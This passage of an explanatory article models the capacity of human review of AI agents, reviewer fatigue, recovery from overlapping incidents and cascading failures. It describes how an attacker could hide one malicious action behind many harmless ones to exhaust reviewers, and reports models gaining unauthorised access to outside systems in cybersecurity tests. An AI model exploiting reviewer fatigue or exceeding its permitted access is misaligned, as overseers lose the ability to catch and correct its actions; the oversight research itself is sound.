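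Wang and Rachev also calculate that if safety rules make some reviews compulsory, no threshold can work unless the long-run average of compulsory cases stays below the team's capacity. Suppose the shop must review eight cases an hour in normal conditions and 20 during drift, which occurs a fifth of the time. The average is 10.4 an hour, so the shop meets this condition with its capacity of 12. But during a five-hour spell of drift, the backlog grows by eight cases an hour to 40. Clearing it takes another ten hours of normal conditions, so the team can still miss every 30-minute window for most of a day.

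When reviewers are overloaded, this policy lets the AI act on cases that a person would otherwise have checked, whereas SARC blocks them. Which is better for a given action again depends on whether allowing a bad action would do more harm than blocking a good one.

### Checking and rework count as work

The shop could give its reviewers an AI assistant that drafts a verdict for them to check. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out when AI assistance of this kind reduces people's total workload. It does so if

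r + p × R < T,

where r is the time a person spends checking the draft, p the probability that an error survives the check, R the average time needed to repair such an error later, and T the time the task takes without AI. The time the AI needs to produce the draft doesn't appear in the condition.

In one example, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes 30 minutes, and 15 per cent of drafts still have an error after the check. Repairing one of these takes about two hours and 20 minutes. Using the AI takes an average of 51 minutes of human time, 30 for checking and 21 for repairs, which saves nine minutes. If a repair took four hours, the average would be 66 minutes, six more than doing the task by hand.

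If an AI saves time on each task, it can stop an overloaded team's queue from growing only if enough tasks go through it. Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, each takes one hour without the AI, and the team can do one hour of work per hour. The excess is 0.1 hours of work per hour, and each task sent through the AI saves 0.15 hours. At least 0.1 / (1.1 × 0.15), or about 61 per cent, of the tasks must go through the AI to stop the queue from growing.

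Waits can rise even when the average workload falls, because a few long repairs delay all the tasks behind them. In the example, with 0.6 tasks an hour, the formula gives a mean wait of 50 minutes without AI and 60 with it. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the time AI saves matters more, and the wait falls from about five hours to three. The waits with and without AI are equal at 0.76 tasks an hour.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long, since every minute of checking delays other cases. In another example, errors become more common and the queue grows, yet the reviewer scrutinises drafts less, raising the threshold for a check from an 11 per cent chance of error to 33 per cent.

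This analysis is theoretical and its numbers are assumed. The time spent on repairs is the hardest of them to measure in practice. If customers or another department correct the errors, the team's records will show a saving that the organisation as a whole hasn't made.

### Tired reviewers

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however many cases they have seen. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. In Turan's model, the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

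r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far and C the number a reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, 60 per cent of them at the 45th and only 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. Tired reviewers approve what they should have stopped.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions never reached the reviewer when the threshold was high, and when it was low the reviewer was too tired to notice them.

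| Cases before tiring | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more cases reduced safety. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With C at 25, a system that sent 88 per cent of harmless actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent 26 per cent kept the reviewer fresh until about 100 harmless actions.

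This is a modelling result, as Turan says. Turan chose how quickly the simulated reviewer tires, and the reviewer never takes a break. The result also depends on the order of the cases. If the reviewer could read the riskiest cases first, adding low-risk ones at the end could not make the earlier reviews worse, so more review would never reduce safety in this model. A reviewer can do this with a daily log of finished actions, but not when agents wait for approval, because the reviewer doesn't know what will arrive next.

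Turan took the idea from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulates experts whose performance improves as they warm up and then declines. Zhang and colleagues based this curve on psychological research but did not fit it to actual reviewers. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day instead of the usual 50, but one case can't show how steep the decline is or where it begins.

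### What studies of people have found

The largest relevant study of real reviewers partly supports the fatigue model. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30 to 37 per cent between the first and second half of each person's reviews. Comments on the code became 22 per cent less frequent between people's earliest and latest reviews, and the median time before a review arrived grew from about four hours to more than 13. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

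The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. The change also took place over months, whereas Turan's reviewer tires within one sitting. A night's sleep might relieve that fatigue without changing a habit of approving code.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests the opposite. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set its own rules in advance, such as "always ask before spending money".

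| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model asks about some | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with the most requests blocked the most unrequested actions. This counts against the idea that fewer requests automatically make people more careful. It doesn't refute the fatigue model, because 18 quick decisions may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in more than the number of requests. The people who decided on everything still approved 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, although some of these were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is therefore probably too optimistic.

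*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Its 36 participants oversaw AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, so more reviewers or longer breaks wouldn't have helped them much. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

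Some users give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Since the collection contains only cases with damage, it can't show how often blanket approval goes wrong. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

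An approval is also poor evidence that the reviewer was paying attention. Railways have long used devices that make train drivers press a pedal or button at intervals to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers learn to respond automatically even when their attention has lapsed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation also weakens the skills that reviewers need. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them practice at the underlying work. These remedies take up reviewers' time, which can greatly lengthen waits when a team is near full capacity. If rotation and training take up 5 per cent of the shop reviewers' time, their capacity falls from 12 cases an hour to 11.4. With 11 cases arriving an hour, the mean wait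 then more than doubles, from 51 minutes to about two hours.

None of these studies measures how many harmful actions a reviewer catches at each point in a shift, which is the curve that Turan's model needs. The shop could measure it by planting known harmful actions in the queue, much as Murray and colleagues planted false values in their expert's material. Planting one in every 40 cases would mean about two a day.

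Waiting times alone could mislead the shop. Suppose that at 11.5 cases an hour the tired reviewers start to skim, and spend ten minutes on each case instead of 15. Erlang-C then gives a mean wait of four minutes instead of 111, but the wait is shorter only because the reviews are less thorough.

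## Second failures during recovery

On the shop's bad Tuesday, the double refunds began while the engineers were still rebuilding the deleted table. Two unconnected faults can overlap like this through bad timing alone. If incidents arrive at a constant rate λ and the recovery window lasts for a time τ, the chance of at least one more incident within the window is

P(second failure) = 1 − e^(−λτ).

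Suppose a company has one incident every 30 days and needs six days to recover. Then λτ is 6/30, or 0.2, and the chance of a second incident during recovery is 18 per cent, the same as for the shop with a one-day recovery. This assumes the safeguards work normally during recovery. If weakened safeguards triple the rate of incidents, λτ rises to 0.6 and the chance to 45 per cent.

The order of the repairs matters too. Suppose the team restores its safeguards in the first two days and spends the other four on the damaged data. The rate is then three times normal for two days and normal for four, so λτ is 0.33 and the chance is 28 per cent. Restoring the safeguards first removes more than half of the extra risk, even though the whole recovery takes just as long. (If incidents trigger one another, all these figures are too low.)

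### Two safeguards under repair

The shop may also want to know how long, on average, it will run before two redundant safeguards are down at the same time. The standard tool is a Markov repair model, which Murray and colleagues left out because the rates are rarely known. Suppose the shop has two monitors, either of which can catch a bad action. Each breaks at rate λ, and engineers repair a broken one at rate μ, so a repair takes 1/μ on average.

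While both monitors work, one or the other breaks at rate 2λ, so this state lasts 1/(2λ) on average. While only one works, either the engineers finish the repair or the remaining monitor breaks. That state lasts 1/(λ + μ) on average, and with probability μ/(λ + μ) it ends in a repair, which puts the system back where it started. The mean time T until both are broken is therefore

T = 1/(2λ) + 1/(λ + μ) + T × μ/(λ + μ),

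and solving for T gives

T = (3λ + μ) / (2λ²).

If each monitor breaks once in 100 days on average, the results are as follows.

| Mean repair time | Remaining monitor breaks before the repair | Mean time until both are broken | Both broken at some point in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% | 2,650 days | 13% |
| 20 days | 17% | 400 days | 60% |
| No repair | 100% | 150 days | 95% |

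One monitor would last 100 days on average, and adding a second without repairing failures adds only 50 days. Nearly all the benefit of the second monitor comes from quickly fixing whichever one breaks.

The mean time can be misleading. In *Mean time to meaningless*, Greenan, Plank and Wylie give the same formula for any number of disks in a storage system and then argue against relying on it. Designers of one archive estimated a mean time to data loss of 1,400 years, but its owner can learn very little from that about the next ten. A mean of 2,650 days, more than seven years, also sounds safer than a 13 per cent chance of total failure in the first year.

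Greenan and colleagues also object that a Markov model has no memory, so if a disk is 90 per cent rebuilt when another fails, the model discards that progress. It also allows some repairs to take almost no time, whereas real ones have a minimum length. They recommend simulation, which can track each repair. The simplification makes little difference for the shop's two monitors. If every repair took exactly 20 days, the chance that the remaining monitor broke during the repair would be 18 per cent instead of 17.

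### One repair crew for many systems

The repair time itself depends on how much else the engineers have to repair. Suppose one engineer looks after n monitors, one for each of the shop's workflows, and repairs them one at a time. The probability that exactly k are broken is

P(k) = P(0) × n! / (n − k)! × (λ/μ)ᵏ,

where P(0) is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If each working monitor breaks once in 100 days on average and a repair takes five days of the engineer's time, the average monitor is out of service for the following time, including its wait.

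| Monitors per engineer | Mean time out of service |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days |
| 10 | 8 days |
| 20 | 19 days |
| 30 | 51 days |

With ten monitors, at least three are broken at the same time on 7 per cent of days. If each had its own engineer, the figure would be 1 per cent. Unlike the reviewers' queue, the backlog of broken monitors can't grow without limit, because a broken monitor can't break again. With 30 monitors, the backlog settles at about ten, which leaves a third of the workflows unwatched.

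### When a disk fails during a rebuild

Storage engineers have dealt with second failures for decades. In a mirrored pair, two disks hold the same data. When one fails, the system copies the other's data onto a new disk. If the surviving disk fails before the copy is complete, data are lost (Colorado State University lecture slides, 2018).

Records of real disks show that second failures during recovery happen more often than the simple model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world*, studied replacements among about 100,000 disks. They found that two drives in a cluster were four times as likely to fail within the same hour as a constant rate would imply, according to a passage quoted in StorageMojo's *Everything you know about disks is wrong* (2007). Han, Lee and colleagues, in *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in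 Production SSD-Based Data Centers*, examined nearly one million solid-state drives at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that correlated failures were common within a server or a rack of servers.

Failures close together also slow repairs. According to *Correlated Failures* (DSHR's Blog, 2021), the rebuilds compete for network bandwidth, which raises the chance of losing data. The bandwidth has the same role as the shop's one engineer. Starting each rebuild immediately worked better than waiting to repair several failures together.

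*Reliability Model of Fault-Tolerant Dual-Disk Redundant Array* allows for part of this by giving the surviving disk a different failure rate during a rebuild. If that rate is λ′, the mean time until both parts are broken becomes

T = (2λ + λ′ + μ) / (2λλ′).

If the failure rate of the shop's working monitor triples while the other is being repaired, the mean time until both are down falls from 2,650 days to 917 with two-day repairs, and from 400 days to 167 with twenty-day repairs.

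### Incidents that arrive too close together

A delta-shock model needs less information. It ignores the individual safeguards and assumes that the system survives any single incident but fails if another arrives within a time δ, which represents the recovery time. Arunachalam (2016), in *Generalized Shock Model Based On The Frequency of Shocks*, gives the mean time to failure for incidents at a constant rate λ and a fixed recovery time τ:

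mean time to failure = 1 / (λ × (1 − e^(−λτ))).

The gaps between incidents last 1/λ on average, and a fraction 1 − e^(−λτ) of them are shorter than the recovery time τ. Dividing the average gap by that fraction gives the average time from an incident to the next one that arrives during a recovery. For the company with one incident every 30 days and a six-day recovery, this is 166 days.

Halving the recovery time would raise this to 315 days, but halving the rate of incidents would raise it to 631 days. Halving the rate has a larger effect because it makes first incidents rarer and also makes a second incident less likely during each recovery. If the two improvements cost about the same and a company can afford only one, it should usually choose prevention.

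Arunachalam also covers systems that can survive several close pairs and fail at the kth. The mean time to failure is then k times as long, or 497 days for k = 3. This version counts every close pair, even one from years ago. Arunachalam suggests a more interesting version in which each shock's effect expires after a while and the system fails only when k effects are active at once. That would suit a response team that can handle two open incidents but not three.

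Nobody appears to have applied delta-shock models to AI systems. The shop could try one using only its incident log and repair times. The model's sharp threshold is unrealistic, however, because with a six-day recovery, a second incident 5.9 days after the first is fatal but one 6.1 days after is harmless.

### Order, spares and dependence

An ordinary fault tree ignores the order of events. If the shop's monitor breaks at ten and an agent deletes a table at eleven, nobody notices. If the deletion comes at nine, the monitor is still working and can catch it. An AND gate treats the two cases alike. Dynamic fault trees distinguish them. Dugan and colleagues invented these trees in the early 1990s, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), by adding gates such as these:

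| Gate | What it represents | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND | Failure only if the inputs fail in a given order | The monitor breaks before the deletion |
| Spare | A replacement takes over when the main part fails | A standby model runs the refund agent |
| Functional dependency | One failure puts other parts out of action | The model provider's outage stops the agents and the monitor |

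*Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) defines three kinds of spare. A cold spare can fail only while in use, a hot spare is as likely to fail when idle as when in use, and a warm spare has a different chance of failing in each state. If the main part and the spare each last an average of 100 days in use and nobody repairs them, the pair lasts an average of 200 days with a cold spare and 150 with a hot one. Treating a standby AI model as a cold spare would be optimistic, because after months without use it may no longer work with the current instructions and tools.

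*A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019) adds repairs to the basic fault tree gates and lets several gates share one spare, which becomes free again once the part it replaced works again. An engineer who stands in for any of several broken monitors could be modelled as a shared spare.

The closest application to AI concerns automated driving. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, a group that includes engineers at BMW, compared several designs in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019). In one, a simpler "safety path" runs beside the normal driving software and takes over if it fails. The researchers calculated that a car with this design has about a 1 per cent chance of failing dangerously within 10,000 hours of operation. Almost all of that risk comes from failures that happen without a period of reduced function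 first. If the car may drive for at most one hour after switching to the safety path, further failures in that hour add only about four chances in 100 million.

The researchers used illustrative failure rates and assumed that the perception and planning software has no faults. The method therefore covers the hardware under an AI system but not the AI's errors. Large trees are also harder to analyse, because a computer has to convert them into Markov models to calculate the results. The largest tree, with 305 elements, needed more than five million states, though an approximation within 1 per cent took 12 seconds.

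### A repair model for AI perception

*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) applies a repair model to the AI itself. Three neural networks read traffic signs and vote on the answer. A network can be healthy, compromised (still answering, but wrong more often) or non-functional. In tests with deliberately inserted faults, healthy networks misread about 6 per cent of signs and compromised ones about 24 per cent. The researchers then used a stochastic Petri net to calculate how often the vote would be right as networks failed and recovered.

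In the model, a healthy network becomes compromised after about 25 minutes on average and stops answering after another 25. Only then does the system detect the fault, and it restarts the network in half a second. Detection therefore takes about 3,000 times as long as repair. Restarting one randomly chosen network every five minutes, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, raised the share of correct answers from 90.3 to 95.3 per cent. This share hardly changed when the routine restarts took up to three seconds each.

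The 25-minute figures come from an earlier estimate, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such times are hard to know. They also assume that the voting and restart mechanisms never fail. Routine restarts would help against corrupted memory or a break-in, but not against a fault present in every fresh copy of the network.

Repair models thus have at least one direct application to AI, which uses simulated failures rather than records of real ones. *Study of Reliability and Availability in Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (2026) also uses Petri nets, but to model the whole safety system of a partly automated car.

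### How long failures go unnoticed

The recovery window starts when the failure does, so it includes the detection delay as well as the repair. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, examined reports of 150 incidents in compound AI systems, which combine a language model with other components such as a document search, tools and a program that coordinates them. On average, people took 12 minutes to detect a crash but 4.2 days to detect a silent failure, in which the system passes its health checks while giving wrong answers. Silent failures made up 51 per cent of the incidents.

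In one of these, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a different model from the one that processed users' questions. The search still returned documents, but most were now irrelevant. The language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

Suppose the shop has its usual 0.2 incidents a day and every repair takes half a day. After a crash, the recovery window lasts just over half a day, and the chance of a second failure within it is 10 per cent. After a silent failure, the window lasts 4.7 days and the chance is 61 per cent. Doubling the speed of repairs would only lower this to 59 per cent, whereas halving the detection delay would lower it to 41 per cent. (These figures treat every delay as average. If a few delays are very long, fewer windows contain a second failure, but some contain several.)

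Some failures stay hidden much longer. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed another batch, which staff identified only in August and which contained a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident on 4 August. Investigators therefore had several incidents to deal with at once, whether or not the incidents had happened close together.

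### How far to trust the 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy's figures describe the reports they collected and are not estimates for AI systems in general. Of these reports, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies. Each report had to document a root cause, and the incident had to have affected users or alerted someone on call. These conditions exclude silent failures that nobody has noticed, so the true average delay may be longer than 4.2 days. It could also be shorter, if people are more likely to write up long-lasting failures.

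Cascades, in which a failure in one component grows as it passes through others, made up 34 per cent of the incidents. The selection also affects this share. Paul and Nandy left out failures with an outside cause, such as a cloud outage, unless the system's own design had amplified them, so outages that didn't spread were excluded. The figure also measures spread within a single incident, so it is neither a branching ratio nor the chance of a second failure during recovery.

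*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) has a much better sample but addresses a narrower question. It covers all 156 high-severity incidents in three months on a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Automatic alarms detected 74 per cent of them, and 96 per cent affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model. However, every incident in the study came with a web error code, so the data are of little use for studying fluent wrong answers.

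Even so, the study shows how easily incidents overlap on a large service. In April 2025, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation. At the three-month average of 1.7 incidents a day, the chance of another high-severity incident within 32 hours is about 90 per cent. Most of these overlaps would involve different endpoints, so the technical damage may stay separate while the engineers' workload adds up.

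### Tests of remedies

Paul and Nandy also tested ways to contain failures. They built a system with six components, inserted 23 kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each fault with and without each remedy.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component after five failures in 30 seconds | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 |
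| Quality gate | Checks one component's output before passing it on | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and usage limits | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |

Systems with at least three of the study's five remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that the comparison is weak, because many companies already retry failed calls at increasing intervals. The faults also came from the list of failure types that the remedies were meant to address, so an unfamiliar fault may be harder to contain.

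Recovery also took minutes, whereas the silent failures in the incident reports lasted days, so it would be a mistake to apply the 71 per cent reduction to a failure that takes four days to find. For the shop, the quality gate is the most relevant remedy because it shortens the detection delay. It added about 120 milliseconds per request in the tests, which matters little for a refund.

### A fault that arrived during an investigation

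In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default amount of reasoning to speed up responses | 0 |
| Early March | Staff start investigating complaints | – |
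| 26 March | A faulty update makes Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions | 22 |
| 7 April | Anthropic restores the higher reasoning default | 34 |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the faulty update | 37 |
| 16 April | A new instruction to write briefly makes the agent's code worse | 43 |
| 20 April | Anthropic withdraws the instruction | 47 |

The faulty update of 26 March was a second failure because it arrived while the earlier March change was still in force and staff were investigating. The instruction of 16 April came after both repairs, so it counts as a second failure only if the recovery window extends to the end of the investigation.

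Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that one fault caused another. If harmful changes arrived at random an average of once a month, a 34-day window would contain another one 68 per cent of the time, so coincidence is enough to explain the overlap. The overlap still made diagnosis harder, because the changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also hid the faulty update from staff, who took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

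During the investigation, staff were running broader tests than usual, and one test showed that the instruction to write briefly had reduced performance by 3 per cent. They withdrew the instruction after only four days. A team on high alert may therefore find some new faults faster, even while it is slower to find others, and a simple model of recovery would leave out this benefit.

In an earlier case, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error began on 5 August 2025 and initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. Before anyone had identified it, Anthropic introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August. A routine change on 29 August then made the routing error worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of the model's requests.

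One of the August faults came from an attempt to fix an old problem properly. In December 2024, engineers had found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they had added a workaround. In August, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug, which now produced wrong results in some configurations. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Eight days later, according to its *Model output quality* (2025) status page, it found that Opus 3 was also affected.

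## When overload causes new incidents

In the repair models, a busy team takes longer to restore its safeguards, while new incidents keep arriving at the same rate. But a busy team also misses more incidents, and if those trigger others, the overload adds to the team's workload.

### A queue fed by clusters

Erlang-C, the formula for the reviewers' waiting times, assumes that cases arrive independently. Suppose one engineer repairs all the shop's incidents. They arrive at the usual 0.2 a day and take three days each on average, so utilisation is 0.6. Now suppose they arrive in clusters, with all the incidents in a cluster appearing at once. Cluster sizes follow a geometric distribution, which means that after each incident there is the same chance that the cluster contains another. If the mean cluster size is m and the utilisation is ρ, the average number of open incidents, including the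 one under repair, is

L = mρ / (1 − ρ),

and the chance that at least k incidents are open is

P(k or more) = ρ × (1 − (1 − ρ)/m)ᵏ⁻¹.

Dividing L by the number of arrivals per day gives the average time from an incident's arrival to the end of its repair.

| Mean cluster size | Average open incidents | Average time to repair | Ten or more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 days | 0.6% of the time |
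| 2 | 3 | 15 days | 8% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 37.5 days | 28% |

The engineer has the same amount of work in every row and is idle 40 per cent of the time. Clusters still cause long waits because the fifth incident in a cluster has to wait for the other four, even if the engineer was idle when they arrived. To get back to an average of 1.5 open incidents with clusters of five, the shop would have to repair incidents 2.6 times as fast, which would cut utilisation to 23 per cent.

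Triggered incidents don't all arrive at the same moment, so this formula is somewhat pessimistic for them. *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes* (Daw and Pender, 2017) studies arrivals that trigger further arrivals, in a system with enough servers that no arrival waits. According to its formulas, if each incident directly triggers 0.5 others on average, the variance of the number of incidents over a long period is four times that of a Poisson model with the same mean. For a single server, *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023) uses the ordinary stability condition, that the average arrival rate must be below the service rate. Triggering therefore makes the queue longer but leaves the limit on utilisation at 1, as long as the amount of triggering doesn't depend on the queue.

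### When missed incidents trigger more

A wrongful deletion can mislead every agent that uses the damaged table unless a reviewer catches it quickly, before many other programs have read the table. Other agents often fail to repair such errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of a team of AI agents in which one planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

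Suppose that a caught incident triggers 0.2 others on average and a missed one triggers 1.5. If the team catches a fraction c of incidents, the branching ratio is

n = 0.2c + 1.5(1 − c) = 1.5 − 1.3c.

| Share caught | Branching ratio | Mean cluster size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 50 |
| Below about 38% | Above 1 | No limit |

When the catch rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the average cluster grows by about one incident. A further fall to 50 per cent adds more than four. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on quiet days would measure a 90 per cent catch rate and conclude that runaway clusters were impossible.

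### Why the overload outlasts its cause

The catch rate depends on how many incidents arrive. Suppose the shop has grown, and 20 incidents a day now arise on their own. Reviewers can examine 40 incidents a day and catch 90 per cent of those they examine. They miss the other 10 per cent, along with any incidents they have no time to examine. As before, each caught incident triggers 0.2 others on average and each missed incident triggers 1.5, and these arrive the next day.

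On a normal day the shop has 30 incidents, 20 of them new and ten triggered the day before. Utilisation is 75 per cent. One day a faulty update causes extra incidents, and the engineers remove it that evening. The table compares an update that causes 20 extra incidents with one that causes 30.

| Day | Incidents after 20 extra | Incidents after 30 extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 63 |
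| 3 | 46 | 68 |
| 4 | 41 | 75 |
| 5 | 35 | 86 |
| 6 | 32 | 102 |
| 7 | 30 | 127 |

After the smaller burst, the shop is back to normal within a week. After the larger one, the number of incidents more than doubles, and about 300 are unopened at the end of day 7, even though the update was removed on the first evening. Reviewers had already missed some incidents by then, and those trigger enough new ones to keep the team overloaded.

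The tipping point follows from the assumptions. On a day with x incidents, where x is above 40, the reviewers catch 36 and miss x − 36. The next day therefore brings

20 + 0.2 × 36 + 1.5 × (x − 36) = 1.5x − 26.8

incidents. This equals x when x is about 54. Below 54 the number falls back towards 30, and above 54 it grows.

The overload can sustain itself even when the branching ratio is below 1. On day 1 of the larger burst, the reviewers catch 60 per cent of incidents and the branching ratio is 0.72, so the burst alone would die out. But the triggered incidents and the usual 20 new ones together exceed the previous day's total. The catch rate does not drop below 38 per cent until day 6.

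Revisiting old incidents would make recovery harder, but the model leaves out this work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model of AI-assisted teams, such rework can increase congestion even when no more tasks arrive from outside.

### Retries that keep a computer service overloaded

Computer scientists call this kind of collapse a metastable failure. A temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there. The most common example is a retry storm. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) illustrates this with a server that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief slowdown makes every request time out, and each customer's program sends its request again. The server now receives 560 requests a second and stays too slow to answer them in time, even after the original slowdown ends.

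In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. In most of the reports that gave a duration, the outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. Huang and colleagues point out that companies choose to run close to capacity because it is efficient. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can serve 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests reach the database.

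A failure at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows how long the effects can last. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an error erased the network address of its DynamoDB database at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025. Another AWS system manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. It must regularly renew a lease on each server, which it could not do without DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire.

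Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., and the system tried to renew the leases. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. The system made no further progress until 4:14 a.m., when engineers limited incoming work and began restarting machines to empty the queues. By 5:28 a.m. it had renewed every lease, three hours after the original fault ended.

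The delayed work then overloaded a second system, which sends out network settings. New machines went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks even when nothing was wrong with them. In response, an automatic safeguard took working capacity out of service, and engineers had to switch the safeguard off. Customers could not start virtual machines normally again until 1:50 p.m. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the lease backlog. It has since announced that it will test that recovery and limit incoming work according to the length of the queue.

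Cutting the load is the usual remedy, and engineers did so directly in over 55 per cent of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that changing the order of work can be better. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step, with a normal load of 30 and a retry every four steps. It recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests grew without limit, even after the load returned to 30. The server used much of its capacity to answer retries of requests it had already answered. Waiting longer between successive retries prevented the collapse. Serving original requests before retries can also prevent it, without the extra delay.

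AI agents also retry failed steps. In Paul and Nandy's collection of incidents, one agent system kept retrying a step over a weekend and spent $2,400 on API calls. In eight of ten incidents with timeouts, a single slow tool reduced the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes. These cases show overload spreading inside AI systems, but the descriptions don't establish that it continued after the tool had recovered, which would make it metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry policies make such failures possible. An operator could examine the same factors for a team of agents.

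### Failures that shift load onto other components

In a power grid, overload spreads because the electricity a failed line was carrying shifts to the remaining lines. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman published CASCADE, a simple model of this, in 2005. It starts with many identical components, each carrying a random load. A disturbance adds some load to all of them, and any component above its limit fails. Each failure adds a fixed amount of load to every other component, which may cause more failures, and the process continues until no more components fail.

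Suppose that when a line fails, the load on each of 100 other lines rises by 0.5 per cent of its capacity. If their loads are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent of capacity, an average of 0.5 lines are close enough to the limit to fail. If the loads are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, twice as many are that close, so each failure causes an average of one more. The branching ratio has risen from 0.5 to 1, even though the lines are just as reliable as before.

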